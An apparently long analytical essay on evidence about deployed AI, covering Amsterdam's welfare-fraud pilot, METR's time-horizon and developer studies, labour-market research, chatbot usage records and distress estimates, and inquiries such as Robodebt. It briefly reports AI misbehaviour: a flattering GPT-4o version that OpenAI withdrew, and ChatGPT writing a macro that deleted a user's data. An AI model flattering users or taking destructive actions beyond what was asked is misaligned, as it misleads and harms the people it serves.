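Smart Check failed as a product, but its pilot revealed the problems before the city put the model into full use. The model had looked fair and accurate in offline tests, but a few months of live use showed that it was neither, and the city stopped using it. Agencies elsewhere have skipped the pilot and let similar systems screen every applicant for years.

Critics reply that the city should never have reached that point. Its Participation Council, which includes people on benefits, had called for an end to the project in March 2022. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that correcting one bias would leave others in smaller groups, and the result for parents supports his view. The critics' objection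 to profiling applicants at all is political, and a pilot could not have resolved it.

A narrower criticism seems right to me*—*the city exposed people to investigation sooner than it needed to.

It had already rechecked flagged applications once without consequences for anyone. Repeating that with the corrected model on new applications would probably have revealed the same faults without requiring any applicant to hand over bank statements.

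Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either, because screening went back to caseworkers, who the city's own analysis had found wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. The public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among its advantages. Anyone considering a similar system would not learn from the entry how the pilot ended.

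### A records agent with continuous checks

Amsterdam had one chance to get its model right, while Canvas Medical, a US company that sells patient-record software, has checked its Hyperscribe agent repeatedly during use. Hyperscribe turns the audio of an appointment into entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription order. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company collects clinicians' comments, changes the software and tests each change on stored cases before release.

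Twenty clinicians wrote the marking criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real appointments. Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84 to 95 per cent. The first three rounds of changes to instructions and structure barely changed it, and the jump came when the company switched to newer underlying models. The checks therefore deserve less credit for the improvement than the paper gives them, though they let the company confirm the new models were better before patients' records depended on them. A quarter of the notes from the last version still scored 80 per cent or less.

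Comments from live use exposed problems that the stored cases could not. Clinicians who paused a recording had to resume it before they could stop it, so the company redesigned the controls. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Between September and December 2025, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, but there were only 107 comments, many perhaps from enthusiasts. The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate without the number of appointments.

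The checks used about $25,000 of computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time, which a software company could afford. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Canvas, did not measure patients' health, so it is unknown whether the checks make patients safer. Among the problems that needed longer investigation, data from one patient appeared in another's record for unclear reasons, and a fault like that could matter more than any change in the median score.

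### What pilots cannot show

Like developers' tests, pilots are usually too small to find rare harms. Even if none of Amsterdam's 1,600 applicants had suffered a particular harm, about 66 of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients could still suffer it.

Pilots are also too short to reveal slow effects. A few months in Amsterdam could not show whether people in need would stop applying for fear of investigation, or whether caseworkers would gradually stop questioning the score. Long use can also distort the evidence. A doctor may respond to a sepsis alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics, which researchers then count as signs of sepsis, so the alert appears to have been right. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not study whether the new version saved lives.

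Full-scale use often removes the conditions that made a pilot safe. In the Thai study, specialists checked every image the program read. Thailand has 200 specialists for 4.5 million patients, so a national programme would have to do without most of those checks. The study could not show how many mistakes would then reach patients.

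## Measurements in workplaces and labour markets

A pilot covers one agency or a few clinics, but economists can follow an occupation across thousands of workplaces. Programming is the easiest occupation to follow, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do. AI developers also test their models heavily on code. Researchers can therefore compare a model's test scores with the code programmers write, the software companies release and the apps people download.

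### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, scores models by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

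A model with a 27-hour horizon can still fail at jobs shorter than 27 hours, so a company can't hand all of them over to it. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. If k is 1, a round number used for illustration, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours. It reaches 98 per cent only on tasks that take a person 33 minutes or less.

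In January one of the method's designers listed its limits, noting that some jobs need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating (METR, 2026). METR's tasks also require little knowledge of a particular company's code and no work with colleagues, unlike most human projects that last months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

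The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a consistent error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

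METR has begun to add tasks that can't be graded automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Newer models were borderline acceptable at this task, though, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly inadequate.

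### Trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers thought AI had saved them about 20 per cent of their time, so surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them may be unreliable.

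The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which used tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up, but the experiment could not establish by how much.

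The main problem, Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research*, was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If they withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the time AI saves. For example, if AI halves the time on four of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20 per cent. If the developers withhold two of those four tasks, the experiment shows a saving of 12.5 per cent. METR is redesigning the study, but any trial that needs a group without AI will have this problem once people depend on the tools.

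METR (2026) also checked whether code that passes a benchmark is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic checks, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some changes were badly written, some broke other code and some did not fix the fault.

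OpenAI's engineers had found that the same benchmark also fails some correct solutions, so it errs in both directions. The agents in METR's check dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what AI can do. A company that allows a round or two of corrections would accept more of the code but would need someone to write the corrections.

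### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

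AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and may have come from better models and automated review, or from something unrelated to AI. The tools were not assigned at random, so the heaviest users may have been people whose output was about to rise anyway.

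The developers evidently wrote more code, though He and colleagues did not measure how useful it was. Staff could have met such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

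| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but a company reverts a change only after someone notices that it is bad, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues say that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. The number of pull requests also grew, so a steady share of reverts means more faults. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and customers may have encountered some of the faults before the company did.

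This company was close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Over nine months, its monthly spending per developer on one of the two main AI tools rose from $42 to $856. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry in that period.

### From code to released software

More code benefits the public only if it ends up in software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the rise to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

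The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that AI users started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a is the amount of AI-assisted coding, b is the amount of human work on everything else, and both have equal weight, the standard formula for output is (0.5a^−3 + 0.5b^−3)^(−1/3). If a rises by 180 per cent, from 1 to 2.8, and b stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30 per cent rise in releases.

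He and colleagues found that review is one bottleneck. Integration is probably another. At the company they studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer collections of code but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Old code tends to have undocumented connections that a programmer has to understand before changing anything.

Demand also limits how much people use apps. They have only so much time, so a third more releases need not lead to more use. Companies write a lot of software for themselves, which never appears in an app store. Flat downloads are therefore better evidence about the consumer market than about the value of all the extra code.

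### Other kinds of work

Programming may be an unusually favourable case for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's output with a human's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it has released stronger models since.

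The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval, and its results were very different. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural plans and games. An AI agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95 per cent.

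GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both supposed to measure economically valuable work, so the gap between their launch scores, 47.6 and 2.5 per cent respectively, is a problem of construct validity. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model produces one document or something similar. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can need a dozen files that work together, and a client may reject all of them if one is broken. A government that used GDPval to estimate how many jobs AI could do would get a much higher number than one that used the Remote Labor Index. Neither number would show how many people employers will stop hiring. The April figure is old for this field, and current agents may do better.

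### Jobs and wages

Payroll records give the clearest sign so far that AI may be affecting employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly, and wages changed little. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak.

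AI is a plausible cause, but the fall began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out, and METR found no time saving for experienced programmers even in early 2025. Other possible causes are technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the rise in interest rates that followed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, but not for a firm deciding that it had too many junior programmers in particular.

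Some evidence suggests that AI helps beginners less. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and others, which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. All of the gain went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code. A study of later tools by He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers, so this difference may already have faded.

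For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including programmers, and linked their answers to official registers of pay and hours, which cover every worker in Denmark. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and the confidence intervals ruled out average changes of more than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time.

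The two studies are compatible, because the Danish study mostly measured the pay and hours of people already employed, and employers can hire fewer beginners without changing either. Both studies end before the coding agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current systems.

### Slow adaptation or generous tests

One explanation for the small effects is that organisations take time to adapt. Computers raised productivity late in the twentieth century only after companies had reorganised their work around them. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target in the tenth month, and its developers gained more as they used AI more. On this view, the tests measure AI's abilities roughly correctly, and larger economic effects will come later.

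The other explanation is that the tests make AI look more useful than it is. OpenAI is a good place to check this, since few organisations can have adapted faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

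Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data that benchmarks badly overstate AI's abilities. Naam estimates that, at 80 per cent success, benchmarks imply a time horizon 33 times as long as the same models achieve on OpenAI's real tasks. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from an index of other tests, not measured by METR, and critics have objected that some of the tasks staff give to agents may be impossible. However, neither problem seems likely to account for a 33-fold difference.

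How much this gap matters depends on how fast performance on real tasks is improving. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-task horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmark figure in about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, and over a slightly longer period the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

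The evidence favours a mixture of the two explanations. Slow adaptation can't explain why maintainers rejected half of the code that had passed its tests, or why OpenAI's own agents fail at so many real tasks. But developers at one company got more out of AI the longer they used it, which generous tests can't explain.

Another reason not to dismiss the tests is that forecasts of their results have often been too low. METR's original trend, a doubling every six or seven months, implied that horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in the nine months after its first paper, but they grew about sixfold. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one new model had raised the estimate from five hours to twelve, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November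 METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which exceeds the forecast but was measured on a different set of tasks.

### What labour statistics can show

Existing statistics are good at detecting large changes after they happen. If AI had put a tenth of a country's programmers out of work, employment and benefit records would show it within months. Registers like Denmark's can also rule out a large average effect, which helps a government under pressure to act on alarming predictions.

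Household surveys are much worse at detecting early changes in small groups. If a survey reaches 150 programmers aged 22 to 25, chance can move that count by 16 per cent in either direction (1.96 divided by the square root of 150), so a real fall of 13 per cent could easily go unnoticed. Payroll and tax records avoid this problem because they cover far more people, but a payroll company's clients may not be typical employers, and many governments can't readily link tax records to occupations.

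Most official statistics also don't record who uses AI or for what. A statistician can see that firms employ fewer junior programmers, but not whether those firms use coding agents more than others do. AI companies' usage data could fill part of this gap. Statistical offices could start more cheaply by adding a few questions on AI use to their regular surveys and linking the answers to pay and hours, as Humlum and Vestergaard did. They should start soon, because they can't go back and ask how people worked before they had the tools.

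Even very good labour statistics would cover only workers and employers. If a company's engineers approve AI-written code without reading it and a customer's payment fails as a result, employment, wages and measured output may show no sign of the problem.

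## Usage records held by AI companies

Companies that run chatbots have a record of nearly everything their users type. OpenAI can see a ChatGPT user's conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, country, subscription plan, stated age and date of first use. These records don't cover all AI use, though. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that some developers let anyone download their models. If a clinic runs one of these models on its own computers, the developer receives no record of how the clinic uses it.

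By July 2025 ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week, far too many for staff to read. Companies therefore use language models to sort the messages and give researchers only the totals.

### Two ways to count conversations

The first method sorts messages into categories chosen in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. A program removed names and other identifying details. A small model then read each message, along with up to ten earlier ones for context, and answered set questions, such as whether the message was probably for work. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, saw only the answers. They checked the method against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

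Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Nearly 80 per cent of use was for practical guidance, information, or writing. Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming, and 1.9 per cent about relationships and personal reflection.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that groups conversations without a preset list of categories, so it can find uses that nobody thought to list. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check deletes those that still contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

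Clio put 94 per cent of 19,476 invented chats with known topics in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real chats are probably harder to categorise because they include sarcasm and slang that a model can misread. In a million real conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10 per cent. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

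A later Anthropic study found that 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations involved programming. This is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2 per cent, which is a share of all messages. Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also have different kinds of users. A government with data from only one product would get a distorted picture of how people use AI.

OpenAI now publishes such data regularly. *From asking to doing* (2026), released in August, was the first edition with figures for individual countries, which anyone can download. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. The share of messages that involved making or analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent. The data cover only accounts that individuals manage, so they exclude a hospital's use through a business contract.

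### Looking for problems nobody predicted

Usage records can also reveal misuse and errors in safety filters. Clio found requests to Claude from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they showed a spam operation, which the company shut down. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. The filters had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

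OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to find faults in ChatGPT's behaviour. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells, and the user lost all their data. A test before release could easily have missed this, because the fault became obvious only when the user complained.

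The method is likely to work worst when bad advice makes people feel better. Users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, so a search for conversations in which users' moods worsened might have missed many of its worst replies.

### People who do read the chats

AI companies can study usage without staff reading every chat, but people still read some of them. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off some of the privacy protections and can trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised employees may read the flagged conversations. The researchers who conducted OpenAI's usage study never saw users' messages, but leaked documents show that other people working for the company read ChatGPT prompts to improve its models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*).

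Hundreds of contractors reportedly read users' ChatGPT conversations. In the European Union, the company that collects the data must tell users about this, according to a 2025 court ruling that Constantin (2026) cites in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Some human reading is hard to avoid, because a company can't know how often its classifiers are wrong unless it compares them with human judgement, but users should know about it before they type.

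### Signs of distress on ChatGPT

A company can hold evidence of a problem for a long time without measuring how common it is. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates of how common these two problems were in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch.

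| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies, live use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs, while the message figure includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million. Some people belong in more than one row. The estimates cover a single week, so they don't show whether the same 1.2 million people are counted every week or the total over a year is much higher.

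The last two columns describe an update to GPT-5 but use different baselines. The live figures compare it with the version of GPT-5 released that August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations. Both columns give relative falls, and OpenAI did not publish the rate of undesired replies in live use, so a fall of 65 per cent could mean from 20 per cent to 7 per cent or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The difference between these is large because 1.2 million people a week could be affected.

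OpenAI also decided which replies were undesired, with advice from clinicians. Two clinicians rating the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If each clinician disapproves of half the replies, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and 74 per cent, the middle of the range, is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each disapproves of only a fifth, chance agreement rises to 68 per cent, and 74 per cent is little better. The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in the live data, the automated tests and the clinicians' ratings, but its size is quite uncertain.

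Later publications have added little on how common distress is. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new estimates, although a court had grouped several lawsuits over users' mental health. If the 0.15 per cent rate still held at September's 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rate may have changed, and only OpenAI has the records to check.

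There is somewhat more evidence about the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives only the direction of early measurements from A/B tests. In the offline test of difficult mental health conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies 88.3 per cent of the time, down from 94.4 per cent for its predecessor. In live use it seemed slightly better, though with low confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its own predecessor in the offline test of emotional reliance but better in live use, with high confidence. The offline tests use close to the worst case, so both results could be right. A regulator that saw only the offline scores might have objected to a model that was better for most users.

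### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI warns that conversations like these are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15 per cent) show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). Both classifier figures are invented and generous.

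| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show signs | 1,500 | 1,485 |
| Show no signs | 998,500 | About 4,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 6,480 |

Only 23 per cent of the flagged users are true cases. The others might be novelists, worried parents or students writing about *Hamlet*. The classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 users without signs, but there are 666 such users for every true case.

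A company that published the raw count would report a rate of 0.65 per cent, more than four times the true one. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates. If q is the share of users flagged, the true share is (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which gives 0.15 per cent here. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result substantially. If the company assumes a specificity of 99.5 per cent, the formula gives 0.05 per cent when the real figure is 99.6 and 0.25 per cent when it is 99.4. OpenAI has not published the error rates behind its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off 0.15 per cent might be.

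False alarms matter more when a company acts on individual cases. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users nominate a friend or relative to be alerted if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that trained staff review each case before sending an alert, and aim to do so within an hour. If reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the true cases and dismissed 90 per cent of the false ones, they would pass on about 1,340 true cases and 500 false ones from the 6,480 flagged users. About 73 per cent of the alerts would then be right, but the reviewers would also have dismissed about 150 people who were in danger.

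Human review on this scale takes a lot of staff. At five minutes a case, 6,480 cases take 540 hours, and a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would need about 16,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with disturbing messages. OpenAI can limit the work because the feature is optional and meant for serious cases, but a stricter threshold also misses more people.

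Companies decide separately how to respond when an alarm is true. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it did not report self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Many alarms can be false, so sending police to the home of everyone a classifier flags would be a bad idea even apart from privacy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of 300,000 medical-advice interactions. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, there would be 300 unsafe answers. An automated marker that wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the safe answers as unsafe would add about 1,500 false alarms. A regulator would therefore need to know the marker's error rate as well as the number of flagged answers, and whether the users were patients or testers playing patients.

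### What happened after the conversation

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may go to hospital, take an aspirin or do nothing. The log is the same in each case unless the person comes back and says what they did. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses only conversations, not their effects in the world. They also note that it is of little use for finding a single extreme case, because it is used to identify patterns across many conversations.

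The logs alone also cannot show what effect the chatbot had on users. People already in crisis use ChatGPT, as they use other products, so the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning cannot all be counted as people it harmed. It may have helped some of them. To measure the effect, a company could compare users who happened to get different versions of the model and later ask both groups how they were, though few people in crisis would answer a survey. Health records would be better evidence. Stein and colleagues want governments to link data on AI use with data on harm, much as the US drug regulator combines population figures with doctors' reports.

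It is hard to tell from a log why a user stopped writing. They may have recovered, found a therapist, switched to another chatbot or died. Users who leave can also distort usage statistics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The analysis leaves out anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. If it also dropped those who gave up later, the figure could be misleading. Suppose 100 people each start with ten messages a day, 40 of them quit, and the other 60 increase to 15. Average use among those who remain would rise by half even though total use fell by a tenth.

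OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their chats for training, people who weren't logged in, banned users and deleted conversations. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, but they may remove many conversations about suicide or abuse, which people have good reasons to delete. The study is therefore much better evidence about ordinary adult users than about children and other vulnerable groups.

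### Whether outsiders should see the data

Companies have a serious privacy argument against giving outsiders access. Conversations can identify someone even without a name, and Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests instead, and found no private information in the groups that Clio produced from 5,000 conversations. That result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from this kind of summary.

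Trade secrecy is a weaker argument for withholding usage data. Figures on who uses a product and for what can show rivals where to compete. Stein and colleagues take this concern seriously but note that publishing some of the data might also create useful competition. Anthropic's researchers concede that competitive pressure discourages companies from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit.

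The case for independent checking is that the same company now chooses what to count, builds the classifier, sets the standard for a good reply and decides whether to publish. OpenAI deserves credit for releasing its distress estimates, which were bound to bring bad publicity. But it did not have to repeat them, and nobody outside the company can test whether the 65 per cent improvement lasted.

Outsiders could do much of this checking without reading anyone's chats. In its usage study, OpenAI linked about 130,000 users to data on their jobs in a "clean room", a computing environment where neither side could see the other's records. The company that held the job data approved each analysis in advance and allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users. A university or regulator could study distress in the same way. It would also have to test the classifier, ideally on conversations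 that users had agreed to share. To measure a specificity of 99.5 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, it would need about 19,000 conversations known to be harmless (1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001²), which is a manageable number. Even with that precision, the estimate of 0.15 per cent could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 per cent.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with simpler requests, such as the number of users and the share of use in each industry. Voluntary agreements are quick but depend on companies' goodwill, and those with the most to hide may be less cooperative. Britain's statistics office can already legally require businesses to answer its surveys, and this power could be a model for compulsory requests.

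Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from some companies to study systemic risks. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. The duty to provide data applies to online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Lawmakers wrote these categories with social media and web search in mind. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. But a private conversation about suicide is neither a public post nor a web search, so it is doubtful that researchers could use the Act to check estimates like OpenAI's.

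## Inquiries, lawsuits and incident reports

A company's usage records seldom show what happened to someone after a conversation, but a court or public inquiry can often find out. It can question the people who were harmed and compel organisations to hand over documents. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. But such investigations tend to start years after the first harm.

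| Case | Kind of system | Status of the harm | Time in use before it stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule, no machine learning | Established by a court and a royal commission | Over 3 years |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Machine learning picked cases, staff decided them | Established by a regulator and parliament | Over 6 years |
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | Machine learning picked cases | Bias measured by journalists, victims not counted | About 4 years |
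| Character.AI and ChatGPT | Language models | Alleged in lawsuits | Still in use |
| Grok's image editing | Image generator | Visible in public posts | A few weeks |

### Robodebt

Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services took a welfare recipient's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two didn't match and the person failed to explain why online, the system could raise a debt. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that this was "not technically an AI system". Robodebt is still useful evidence, because an agency can skip the same checks when it buys a machine-learning model.

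Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, claims a benefit and truthfully declares no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rate), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,525 that she doesn't owe. Australian law based the benefit on what people actually earned each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

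Before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, and staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

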